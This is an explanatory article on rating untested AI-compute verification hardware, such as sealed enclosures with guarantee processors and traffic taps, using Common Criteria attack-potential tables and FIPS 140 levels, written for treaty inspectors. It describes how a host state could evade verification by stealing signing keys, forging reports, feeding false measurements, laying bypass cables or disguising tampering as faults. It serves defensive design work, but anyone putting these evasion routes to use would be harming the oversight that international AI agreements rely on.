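# Grading untested AI verification hardware with Common Criteria attack potential ratings and FIPS 140 levels

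## What a resistance grade measures and what an inspectorate needs to know

A verification device is hardware installed at an inspected site that records or limits what AI chips do there and reports to an outside party. Many proposals for international agreements on AI depend on such devices. If two states each promised not to train a model above a certain size, for example, neither would want to rely on the other's word. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort could change this. One of their proposed schemes requires purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres that still has to be built. A state deciding whether to sign would therefore have to judge how hard the hardware is to cheat before anyone has seriously tried to cheat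 it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such device. A sealed enclosure holds one or more AI accelerators (specialised chips for training and running large models) and a small auxiliary computer called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerators and the outside world and can read the instructions and data that go in and out. It then uses a private key that never leaves the enclosure to sign a claim, for example that a certain model took fewer than a stated number of arithmetic operations to train. Outsiders can check the signature without learning the exact number or anything else about the model.

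The value of those reports depends on the enclosure, because anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports, and anyone who rewires the inside can give the guarantee processor false inputs. The enclosure stands in a building that belongs to the host state, the state under inspection, which controls the doors, the power and the staff and has a reason to cheat. The inspectorate is the international body or rival state that relies on the reports and occasionally sends people to examine the device. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that could withstand attacks by highly motivated nation states. They are confident that some version is feasible, though they add that early versions may have to compromise on security.

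### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance makes intrusion hard through measures such as a tough casing, resin around the circuits, and wiring buried where a probe cannot easily reach it. Tamper evidence means that intrusion leaves signs an examiner can find afterwards, such as a broken seal. Tamper response means that the device reacts to intrusion, usually by erasing its keys and sometimes by destroying the chip. A single enclosure can combine all three.

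Which kind of tamper protection matters most depends on the promise being verified. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that tamper evidence is enough for verifying what a state has already done, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. They reason that a state under a verification treaty is a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it, because a state willing to cheat openly has no need to fool a device. But a state could openly break a promise about future use by cutting out the guarantee processor, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the cut succeeds. Tamper-evident enclosures are probably quicker to build, since they need no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

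Petrie and Aarne also describe a hybrid, the physically unclonable function, which derives the secret key from physical quirks of the enclosure, such as the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in its wall. Cutting the mesh changes these properties, so the key can no longer be derived. But deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors react in roughly milliseconds, so a fast attack might get through unless the design also includes active sensors.

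Tamper evidence only helps if someone inspects the hardware. Tamper response erases the key and so stops the signed reports, which the inspectorate will notice, but hardware also fails without tampering. Petrie and Aarne cite a Llama 3 training run by Meta on 16,000 accelerators that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. A host state that wrecked a few enclosures while learning to open them could hide the failures among such breakdowns.

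### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Two established schemes grade how well hardware resists attack. The more general one is the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation (Common Criteria), a standard that a group of governments publishes for judging the security of any IT product, from copiers to chips.

An evaluation begins with a document called the security target, which sets out the threats to the product, the developer's assumptions about where the product will run, and the security requirements that follow from both. For the sealed enclosure, it would presumably name the signing key as something to protect and opening the case as a threat. The security target also defines the target of evaluation, the exact product, version and configuration being examined. A later version, or the same version with a different setting, is a different target of evaluation.

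An evaluation laboratory then reviews the developer's design documents, tests the product and looks for ways to break it. It gives each requirement a pass or a fail. Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the product passes overall only if it passes every requirement. A certification body, which the standard calls the evaluation authority, monitors the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The sponsor who requests the evaluation may be the developer, but the laboratory and the certification body must be separate from the sponsor, the developer and each other.

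So the grade is a claim made at the start of the evaluation, and the certificate confirms it. The laboratory does not attack the device until it fails and record how long that took. Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) warns buyers that a result is meaningful only for the properties evaluated and the methods used, and that an unsuitable combination of properties and methods can produce a meaningless result.

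The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria is the one to read for now. ISO and IEC publish the same criteria as standard 15408, and they released a new edition of Part 1, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026. Its list of changes consists mostly of revised terminology, tidier conformance rules and corrections. Certificates numbered for 2026 in *Current certifications*, a list from Combitech, a Swedish company that runs an evaluation laboratory, still cite the 2022 edition.

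### Assurance levels and attacker levels

Common Criteria certificates usually state an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. An EAL is a package of requirements covering design documents, user guidance, the developer's working practices, functional testing and vulnerability analysis. Only vulnerability analysis deals directly with how strong an attacker the product withstands, so an EAL should not be read as a rating of a device's resistance to attack. Vulnerability analysis has its own scale, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) matches EALs to AVA_VAN levels as follows.

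| EAL | AVA_VAN level in the package | Attacker whom the product should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None named; the evaluator searches public sources for weaknesses and tests the product |
| 2 | 2 | Basic attack potential |
| 3 | 2 | Basic |
| 4 | 3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 5 | 4 | Moderate |
| 6 | 5 | High |
| 7 | 5 | High |

A higher EAL does not always mean that a product must resist a stronger attacker. EAL7 adds formal design analysis and more complete testing to EAL6, but the attacker that the product must resist is equally strong at both levels. EAL2 and EAL3 also match each other in this respect.

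Developers can also augment a package by adding a component or replacing one with a higher component from the same family. Augmenting EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 adds a claim of resistance to High attackers, which plain EAL5 does not include. Other augmentations don't change the claimed resistance. For example, Combitech lists an authentication product from OpenText at EAL3 augmented with ALC_FLR.3. That component covers the developer's procedures for dealing with flaws, so the claim is still only for resistance to Basic attackers. The inspectorate therefore needs to ask for the sealed enclosure's AVA_VAN level.

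The attacker categories are based on attack potential, which Common Criteria defines as a measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability in the target of evaluation. The laboratory scores that effort in points, using tables that cover factors such as time, expertise and equipment. A weakness that takes more effort to exploit than the claimed level covers is called a residual vulnerability. It is still present in the product, but only an attacker stronger than the developer anticipated could exploit it.

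A certified product can have any number of residual vulnerabilities, and the laboratory does not have to look for them. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators need not test for attacks above the claimed level, and that the procedure tends to leave out attacks two or more categories higher. This is sensible for a copier, but when the presumed attacker is a government, the attacks that the laboratory does not have to test for may be the ones that matter.

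### What a FIPS 140 validation is

FIPS 140 is a narrower US federal standard for cryptographic modules, meaning hardware or software that holds keys and uses them to encrypt or sign. A guarantee processor that signs reports inside a sealed enclosure fits that description fairly well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current version, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, in 2019.

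The vendor takes the module to an accredited laboratory, which tests it against FIPS 140's requirements in eleven areas, including physical security. The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the programme validates the module at one of four levels. Broadly, a FIPS laboratory checks whether the module has the protections required for the chosen level, while a Common Criteria laboratory estimates how much effort an attack would take.

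NIST writes that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and it leaves the remaining risk with whoever operates the module. Its examples of adversaries are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and it asks designers to aim to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. A state that hopes to get ahead in AI by cheating on a treaty could have a very large amount to gain.

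The grades in both schemes are ordinal, which means they give an order but no meaningful distances or ratios. NIST calls its own FIPS 140 levels "increasing, qualitative". Level 4 ranks above level 2, but that doesn't make it twice as secure, and the step from level 1 to level 2 need not add as much security as the step from level 2 to level 3.

### The chance of noticing

The inspectorate, by contrast, wants to know whether it would find out if the host state cheated. Detection probability is the chance that it would, and it is defined only for a specified violation, attacker, inspection plan, and time limit.

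Suppose a data centre holds 1,000 enclosures, and each year inspectors pick 100 at random and examine them closely enough to detect any that have been opened. If the host state opens one enclosure, the chance of catching it within a year is 10 per cent. If it needs to open twenty, the chance of catching at least one is about 88 per cent. Petrie and Aarne concede that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they rely on this effect in doubting that anyone could do so undetected across a large fraction of a data centre.

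The chance of detection depends just as much on the other conditions. A host state that has practised on spare enclosures may reseal them so well that inspectors recognise only half of the opened ones they examine. The chance of detection then falls to 5 per cent if one enclosure was opened and about 64 per cent if twenty were. Under the original assumptions, five annual inspections raise the chance of finding a single opened enclosure from 10 to about 41 per cent, provided that the signs of opening last. Whether that is useful depends on what the host state could do with the chips in the meantime. The inspectorate also has to keep false alarms rare, because declaring every scratched enclosure a violation would catch every cheat, but the false accusations would wreck the treaty.

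None of these figures comes from a Common Criteria or FIPS certificate. Common Criteria has no criteria for administrative security measures not directly related to the product's security functions, and a schedule of inspection visits appears to be such a measure.

### Grading what nobody has attacked

The verification devices in these proposals are untested in the sense that there is no record of capable attackers trying and failing to defeat them. Ordinary engineering tests do not provide such a record. Neither does a lack of published breaks, because capable attackers may have had no reason to try, and an intelligence service that succeeded would be unlikely to publish.

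A resistance grade describes the effort an attack demands, but a treaty inspectorate needs to know how likely it is to notice the attack. Can the grade substitute for that probability, or at least help estimate it?

Measuring the chance of detection directly would take blind trials in which a skilled team opens and reseals some enclosures, and examiners then try to tell them from untouched ones. No such data exist for hardware that is still being designed, so people use grades instead. The grading schemes already have accredited laboratories, published tables and decades of use; the first version of FIPS 140 dates from 1994.

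Petrie and Aarne suggest that a certification process similar to FIPS 140 could be used for the guarantee processor. In April 2025, they counted four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and a firm named Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne considered it unclear how the devices would fare against state-backed attackers.

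## Defining the device, the attacker and what counts as defeat

Before a laboratory can score an attack on a verification device, someone has to define what the device includes, who is attacking it, and what the attacker must achieve. A mistake in these definitions invalidates the grade, however careful the later work, because the laboratory will have scored an attack that the host state doesn't need to carry out.

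### Three proposed devices

The sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor could take several forms. Petrie and Aarne favour what they call an interlock, in which the guarantee processor sits on the only path into the accelerator. They would build it by modifying the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Outside engineers may be able to do this without the chip designer's help.

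The size of the enclosure is still undecided. It could surround one chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or the whole data centre. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design because they need less fitting to a particular accelerator. But the more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more likely one of them will need repair, and an attacker who gets in can reach them all. Cooling is difficult at any size because a current accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, and that heat has to pass through a wall meant to keep probes out. One suggestion is to keep the coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass only the heat through the wall.

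In April 2025 this was mostly a design and a work plan, though a prototype could take high-resolution power measurements. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting known tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing an open-source guarantee processor another 10 to 40. If the parts fitted together easily, deployment could come within two to four years. Their plan includes attacks by a red team, experts hired to break the device, only as something the project would "ideally" have.

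*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a different device, in which simple non-programmable network taps copy the AI servers' traffic and send the inspectorate only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the data but no longer matches if anyone changes them. The host state keeps the data. Later the inspectorate picks some hashes at random, and the host state must feed the matching data into a secured computer system on the site, which checks them and releases only an answer in an agreed format.

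Cankaya thinks that off-the-shelf parts would work in principle, but the proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya wants critics to look for weaknesses in the design before anyone attacks the device in a laboratory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the strongest kind of tap, which captures all the traffic between AI chips, would require redesigned hardware next to the chips. Taps further away are easier to fit but capture less.

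On-chip metering builds the record-keeping into the accelerator. It relies on secure boot, a start-up check that lets the chip run only approved system software, to stop the owner from replacing the software that counts operations. The chip signs the counts with a private key stored on it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They expect such mechanisms to be able to supply trustworthy figures for workload size or the hours a chip has run. They list protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

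The on-chip option is the most mature of the three as a product, because Nvidia and other designers already sell chips with parts of it, such as secure boot. But Baker and colleagues doubt that these features are robust in current chips or will be in the next generation. A flaw in the silicon is usually permanent. In their example, replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices are easier to replace, and their designers can put security first, but Baker and colleagues expect both on-chip and external devices to remain open to circumvention until research has made substantial progress.

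### The asset is a true report

Payment cards and key-storage modules exist to protect secrets. A verification device also holds a secret, its signing key, but the key matters only because it authenticates the device's reports. The host state may be able to obtain a false report without learning the key.

Petrie and Aarne describe how a guarantee processor could plug into a spare expansion slot in the server and read the accelerator's memory from there. The readings would pass through several other components, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake them. The guarantee processor would then sign a wrong figure with a genuine key, inside a case that nobody had opened. If the security target listed only the key as an asset, the laboratory would have no reason to treat this as a successful attack.

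The security target should therefore name the truth of the verification device's reports as the main asset. The host state defeats the device if the inspectorate accepts a false report from it and a later examination finds no sign of the attack.

Both halves of this definition are necessary. If the host state forges reports for a month and inspectors then find the hole it drilled, it has gained a month of unobserved computing but has been caught, which a covert adversary wants above all to avoid. If it opens an enclosure and reseals it perfectly but never sends a false report, it has learned something useful for later but has not yet deceived anyone.

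The definition also has to assume that inspectors examine the device. Otherwise any device would count as defeated wherever inspectors never came, and the grade would depend on how many sites they visited. The chance that inspectors pick a given enclosure belongs in the calculation of detection probability, while the grade should describe how hard it is for an attack to escape detection during the examination.

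A report should count as false only if its error exceeds the margin the treaty allows for honest measurement. A device that infers the number of operations from power consumption, for instance, will never get it exactly right. Baker and colleagues think that external devices suit agreements that can tolerate leaving a small fraction of computing undeclared.

The definition does not fit a device that must also enforce a promise about future use, because the host state can succeed against such a device by cheating openly.

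### Destroying the device, stealing its key and going around it

Smashing or unplugging the device doesn't count as defeating it, because the inspectorate can notice that the reports have stopped. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that the inspectorate can investigate any that stop sending it. Cankaya likewise argues that switching off network taps achieves little, because the inspectorate will notice the missing hashes unless the attacker also makes the taps produce plausible forgeries. Destroying a device can still help the host state, which may learn from the wreckage or use the chips unobserved until someone comes to look.

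Stealing the key is far more serious. The host state could close the enclosure again and leave the guarantee processor running. Because it owns the network cables, it could replace the genuine reports with forged ones that carry valid signatures. It would not have to rewire the accelerators, which would keep working through their normal connections. If the theft left no trace, that enclosure would be worthless to the inspectorate for as long as the key remained valid.

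The damage might also spread beyond the device attacked. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an accelerator that sends data to many others encrypts the data with a single key that all the recipients share. An attacker who breaks into one recipient can therefore read or fake the sender's transmissions. The sender could limit the faking by occasionally signing with its own private key, which the recipients do not have.

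Going around the device means using chips that it does not monitor. The host state might fill a secret building with undeclared accelerators. The enclosures in the declared data centre would be untouched, and their reports would all be true. Baker and colleagues therefore separate accounting for known data centres from showing that no hidden ones exist. For the second task, they suggest tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, with help from satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The enclosure's grade would matter here only if the devices made accelerators unusable without a licence, because hidden accelerators would then be of little use.

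The host state can also bypass a device inside a declared site, for example by hiding a cable between two clusters it has declared separate. Whether the device's grade covers this depends on what counts as part of the device. If an enclosure surrounds every connection to the accelerators, the host state has to break into it to add a cable, but it can lay a cable past a network tap without touching the tap.

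| What the host state does | What the inspectorate receives | Is the device defeated? | Does a device grade cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys or unplugs the device | Nothing | No | No; the treaty needs a rule for missing reports |
| Steals the key and forges reports | False reports with valid signatures | Yes, if an examination finds no sign | Yes |
| Feeds the device false measurements | False reports with valid signatures | Yes, if an examination finds no sign | Only if the target of evaluation includes the measuring path |
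| Lays a cable past the device | True reports on part of the traffic | No, but the system has failed | Only if the device encloses every connection |
| Trains on undeclared chips elsewhere | True reports on the declared chips | No, but the system has failed | No |

### Grading the chip when the system matters

A developer could buy a security chip that already has a high grade, use it as the guarantee processor, and quote the chip's certificate for the whole enclosure. The certificate would be genuine, but its target of evaluation covers only the chip. The laboratory would not have examined the case, the intrusion sensors or the wires from the accelerators, so the faked memory readings would work as well against this chip as against a cheap one.

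A grade for the complete enclosure is much better, though it still doesn't cover some ways of producing a false report. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method for counting the operations used to train a model. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of the operations done on its own accelerator and on any others whose results it has used. It attaches the log to all the data it sends, so the count follows the model through the cluster.

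Data from outside is the weak point, because a developer could save a half-trained model, bring it back in disguised as ordinary training data, and restart the operation count from zero. To stop this, an auditor could vouch for outside data, or the system could refuse any data that the auditor had not first seen some months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 operations would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. The developer in this example never attacks any hardware and is constrained only by the rule about outside data, so that rule has to be in the security target, or the inspectorate has to check it separately.

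Software updates pose a similar problem, because someone who stole the keys that authorise them could change the counting rules in every enclosure without opening one. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to sign each update. A laboratory can test whether the enclosure rejects an update with too few signatures, but someone else would have to examine how safely each government stores its signing key.

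### When the guard is the attacker

A security target for ordinary data-centre equipment can assume that the owner locks the doors and vets the staff. The laboratory can then disregard attacks that need a long time alone with the equipment. For a verification device, the same assumption would exclude the main threat from the evaluation, because that threat is the host state, which owns the building.

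Commercial security features can be built on this assumption. Nvidia's confidential computing, for instance, is meant to protect data from other users of a machine and from the company that runs it. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim in early 2025 that the feature would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. That may be adequate for a cloud customer, but a host state can take the machine to a workshop and tamper with it there.

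Cankaya models the attacker as a government working with all its domestic companies, so the data-centre operator and its security staff are part of the attack. The attacker can also practise in secret on replicas and wait until a method works reliably. Petrie and Aarne want the device's design to be open source so that all sides can check it for backdoors, but this would also give the attacker accurate plans for the replicas. They also warn that a state may take part in the design work and steer it towards an enclosure with a weakness that only that state knows about, such as vulnerability to a particular kind of laser attack.

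Guards can still help protect the device. Cankaya considers it unlikely that anyone will soon make hardware whose tamper protection is fully reliable against such an attacker without physical monitoring. The proposal therefore calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, which devices they touch and how the cables run, and suggests using cameras, sensors or vetted guards from diverse backgrounds. A laboratory may reasonably assume a guarded site if the inspectorate controls the guarding. The security target must then state that condition, because the grade will no longer hold if the host state takes over the cameras.

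### Visits, faults and alarms

The effort needed to hide an attack depends on what inspectors can examine. In Cankaya's scheme, they check a random sample of seals, sensors and simple optical parts, but each side distrusts any chip not made and assembled in its own country, even after an inspection. Baker and colleagues are less pessimistic and suggest stripping a random sample of chips layer by layer and scanning them under a microscope. This destroys the sampled chips, so it can show only that the rest of the batch is probably sound.

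The host state will want limits on inspections, since inspectors might be spies. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control the inspected side's representatives have accompanied inspectors at all times. A specification should list the instruments that inspectors may bring. If the list omits X-ray machines, the attacker can escape detection with a repair that only an X-ray would reveal.

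The treaty must also specify what happens when an enclosure stops reporting. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a data centre with 8,000 accelerators would have about four interruptions a day. Most of these would presumably not stop an enclosure from reporting, but the inspectorate can't treat every fault as an attack.

Cankaya borrows from cryptography the rule that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the host state can pass off half of its detected attempts as malfunctions, the expected penalty falls by half, however good the device is. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on an investigation procedure that always attributes the anomaly to either technical error or malice.

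Baker and colleagues list steps that such a procedure could include. The inspectorate would first ask for an explanation, then inspect the suspicious area more intensively, then demand access that the treaty does not normally allow. In extreme cases, it could ask the host state to switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state cannot build a large violation from many small incidents that each look accidental.

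Broken devices need their own rule. If the host state may scrap them itself, it can practise tampering on the enclosure of every device that genuinely fails. Petrie and Aarne see a related danger in domestic regulation, where a company might report devices it had tampered with as lost. The simplest remedy is for the inspectorate to collect every failed device unopened.

### Specification of an example enclosure

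The enclosure specified below is hypothetical, and its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. It combines the interlock with a conductive mesh and a circuit that erases the key. It counts all operations because automatic recognition of training is still on Petrie and Aarne's list of tasks. Each enclosure reports only its own count, so a host state that opens one can hide only the work done inside it.

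How large a violation must be to matter is also an assumption. Cankaya asks how much covert computing would be consequential but leaves the question open. Negotiators would have to answer it before anyone could say how many enclosures a cheating state needs to defeat.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Promise | The host state performs no more than an agreed number of operations in this data centre each quarter |
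| Site | One declared data centre, which the host state owns, staffs and guards; 1,000 enclosures in use |
| Contents | Eight accelerators and one guarantee processor, which sits on the only data path in or out |
| Case | Metal case the size of a server tray, with conductive mesh inside every wall, a unique seal on each joint, and a closed cooling loop |
| Reaction to intrusion | Battery-powered sensors watch the mesh, temperature and supply voltage, and erase the signing key if a reading leaves its permitted range; the accelerators survive |
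| Reports | An "all OK" signal every hour and a signed count of operations every week; each enclosure has its own key |
| Target of evaluation | The complete closed enclosure in one exact version, including sensors, firmware and the wiring between the accelerators and the guarantee processor |
| Outside the target | The update-signing keys, the inspectorate's computers and the search for undeclared chips |
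| Assets | The truth of the weekly count, and the signing key as a means of protecting it |
| Attacker | The host state and its companies, with the full design documents and undisturbed access between inspections |
| Spares | 50 enclosures in the host state's store; inspectors count them but do not examine them, so the host state can practise on them |
| Inspections | One visit a year; inspectors choose 100 enclosures at random on arrival, with host representatives present |
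| Permitted examination | Comparison of the seals with factory photographs, electrical measurement of the mesh through an external socket, and X-ray images of the case; no opening on site |
| Silence or alarm | The host state leaves the enclosure closed and replaces it with a spare; the inspectorate collects it within 30 days and opens it in its own laboratory |
| Innocent failures | About 20 enclosures a year |
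| Defeat of one enclosure | The inspectorate accepts counts that are more than 5 per cent too low for 13 weeks in a row, and the permitted examination then finds no sign of the attack |
| Violation that matters | Defeat of 20 enclosures at once, which hold 2 per cent of the site's accelerators |
| Chance that an examiner recognises a skilfully resealed enclosure | Unknown; nobody has run a blind trial |

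## Scoring an attack with the Common Criteria tables

An evaluation laboratory scores an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to it and equipment that the attacker needs. A higher score means that the attack is more demanding and the device more resistant. The Common Criteria methodology gives the example of a computer terminal that asks for a pass number of four to six digits. A user who picks only four digits has about 5,000 numbers to choose from, and the terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker would get in after about 42 hours on average. The attacker needs no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment. The attack scores 1 point because it takes days rather than hours, and a product with such a weakness fails at every AVA_VAN level.

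Defeating the example enclosure would take far more effort, but the score also depends on which table the laboratory uses. Common Criteria has a general table for all products and lets a certification body require a different one. The EU's certification scheme has separate tables for smartcards and for hardware devices with security boxes. A security box is a protective casing around electronics, such as a payment terminal's, so the security-box table presumably applies to the enclosure.

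### What counts as one attack

The laboratory scores the whole attack path, from the first preparations to the attacker's goal. Under *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a path ends only when the attacker could gain access to something the device protects, so getting past one security function is not enough.

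The example enclosure's main asset is the truth of its weekly count, so the attack path has to continue until the enclosure is closed again, would pass the permitted examination, and sends false counts.

Most attack paths have several steps, but the laboratory is not allowed to score each step separately and add up the results. Suppose an attack needs the same expert and milling machine at three steps. In the security-box table, one expert and one specialised machine together earn 5 points when the attacker is working out the attack. Scoring the steps separately would give 15 points, even though the attacker needs only one expert and one machine.

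The laboratory adds the hours for all steps, because each step takes more time, and looks up the points for the total. For expertise, knowledge and equipment, it normally uses the highest level that any step requires.

### The factors

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The general table gives 0 points for up to a day and 19 for more than six months, so time can contribute more than any other factor. The top level in the security-box table is "more than a month". That table counts working hours, with 8 to a day, 40 to a week and 180 to a month. When a process runs unattended, the laboratory divides its hours by three, because a computer can work around the clock. A computation that runs for 12 days, or 288 hours, therefore counts as 96 hours. Every project above 180 hours falls in the top level, so one of 200 hours earns the same points for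 time as one of 20,000.

Expertise has four levels. A layman has no relevant skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves and can follow an established procedure. An expert can devise a new attack or adapt an old one to a new target. "Multiple experts" applies when different steps of the attack need expert skill in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and the physical manipulation of hardware. Several experts in the same field do not qualify for this level, and under the general methodology several proficient people are still rated proficient.

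Knowledge means information about this particular product. Public information is available to anyone or to any customer. The developer gives restricted information only to known recipients, for example under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information covers the internal design and stays within particular teams. The general and smartcard tables also have a critical level for information that very few people can see. If an attacker could make up for not having secret documents with more time and skill, the laboratory has to consider that lower-scoring route. For security boxes, ENISA requires the laboratory to explain why extra time and skill would not be enough before it awards points for critical information.

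Access covers the number of devices the attacker uses up and the time the attacker must spend with a device at risk of detection. The general table combines these in one factor, the window of opportunity. Access is unlimited if the attacker runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough devices. It is easy if the attack takes less than a day and fewer than ten devices, moderate if it takes less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult beyond either limit. The smartcard table scores only the number of devices, since someone who buys a card can take it home and work on it indefinitely. The security-box table scores samples and the window of opportunity separately.

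Equipment is standard if the attacker can buy it easily, like a drill or an ordinary computer. Specialised equipment, such as a precise milling machine, takes more effort to obtain. Bespoke equipment has to be specially made, is very expensive, or is subject to controls on who can buy it. If separate steps need clearly different sets of specialised equipment, the laboratory rates the sets together as bespoke.

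An attacker can partly substitute one of these factors for another. In the security-box table, using sensitive rather than restricted knowledge to work out an attack adds 1 point. If the extra knowledge shortens that work from more than a month to less than one, the time score falls by 2, so the total falls by 1. The laboratory should then use the lower total.

No table gives points for motivation, so a highly motivated attacker and a barely motivated one would earn the same points if they used the same people, equipment and time. Common Criteria treats motivation as part of attack potential in principle, but according to its methodology, the probability of an attack is hard to derive from motivation except at the extremes. A developer considers motivation when deciding which level to claim.

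The general table has one column of points for the whole attack:

| Factor | Levels and points in the general methodology |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two months 7; up to three months 10; up to four months 13; up to five months 15; up to six months 17; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
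| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not exploitable |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Common Criteria describes these values as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments to suit the technology. An evaluator can also choose a value between two levels when a case is near the boundary. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects the 2022 edition. Many of the corrections are mandatory, so a laboratory has to read the methodology together with them.

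### Why smartcards have a separate table

The general table does not separate the effort of working out an attack from the effort of repeating it. The smartcard industry wanted that separation because, as ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) explains, organisations that rely on certified cards need to know how hard an attack would be once somebody had published instructions for it. A bank with millions of identical cards would probably worry much more about an attack that took months to work out but that anyone could then repeat in an afternoon than about one that took months on every card.

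Smartcard companies, laboratories and certification bodies developed the table through working groups of SOG-IS, a European agreement on security certification. The EU scheme has taken over the groups' work. The security-box table has a similar origin and makes the same distinction.

Identification is the effort of creating the attack and demonstrating that it works, including building any test equipment. It is assumed to produce a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the effort a different attacker needs to repeat the attack on another unit using that script. This often takes less time and skill, and information already in the script does not add points again.

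The laboratory adds the points for identification and exploitation because an attacker must both work out the attack and repeat it on the user's device to do harm. An attack with 30 points for identification and 7 for exploitation has the same total as one with 21 and 16, but it is easier to repeat. That makes it more worrying in a data centre with 1,000 identical enclosures, so the inspectorate should ask for both subtotals.

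Under the smartcard rules, exploitation earns no points if identification has exposed a master key shared by every card, because the script then contains the key and nothing is left to extract. Each example enclosure has its own signing key, which avoids this problem.

Points for inventing an attack can also expire. If a laboratory develops a new technique, the time and expertise spent inventing it count only until a date set by the certification body. After that, the technique counts as known. An unchanged device can therefore score lower in a later evaluation.

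### The two EU tables

These are the points for smartcards and similar devices:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Less than one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Less than one month | 3 | 6 |
| | More than one month | 5 | 8 |
| | More than four months, in justified cases | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
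| | Proficient person | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
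| Equipment | No equipment | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard equipment | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised equipment | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke equipment | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple types of bespoke equipment | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | Not applicable |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not applicable |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not applicable |
| | Critical | 9 | Not applicable |

Open samples let the laboratory run its own test software or switch off some protections. Samples with known secrets hold a key the laboratory already knows, so it can quickly check whether an attack has recovered that key. An ordinary attacker may not have such samples, so the laboratory scores the attack path both with and without them and normally takes the lower total.

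A "not practical" entry for any factor gives the path a High rating, regardless of its other points. The limit for samples depends on how many units the developer expects to make. With a production run of 20,000, an attack is not practical if identification takes 1,025 samples or exploitation takes 248. For the 1,050 example enclosures, including spares, the same formula gives limits of 103 and 36.

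The points for hardware devices with security boxes are as follows:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Up to one day | 1 | 2 |
| | Up to one week | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to one month | 3 | 4 |
| | More than one month | 5 | 7 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient person | 1 | 1 |
| | Expert | 2 | 3 |
| | Multiple experts | 5 | 6 |
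| Knowledge of the target | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 3 | 4 |
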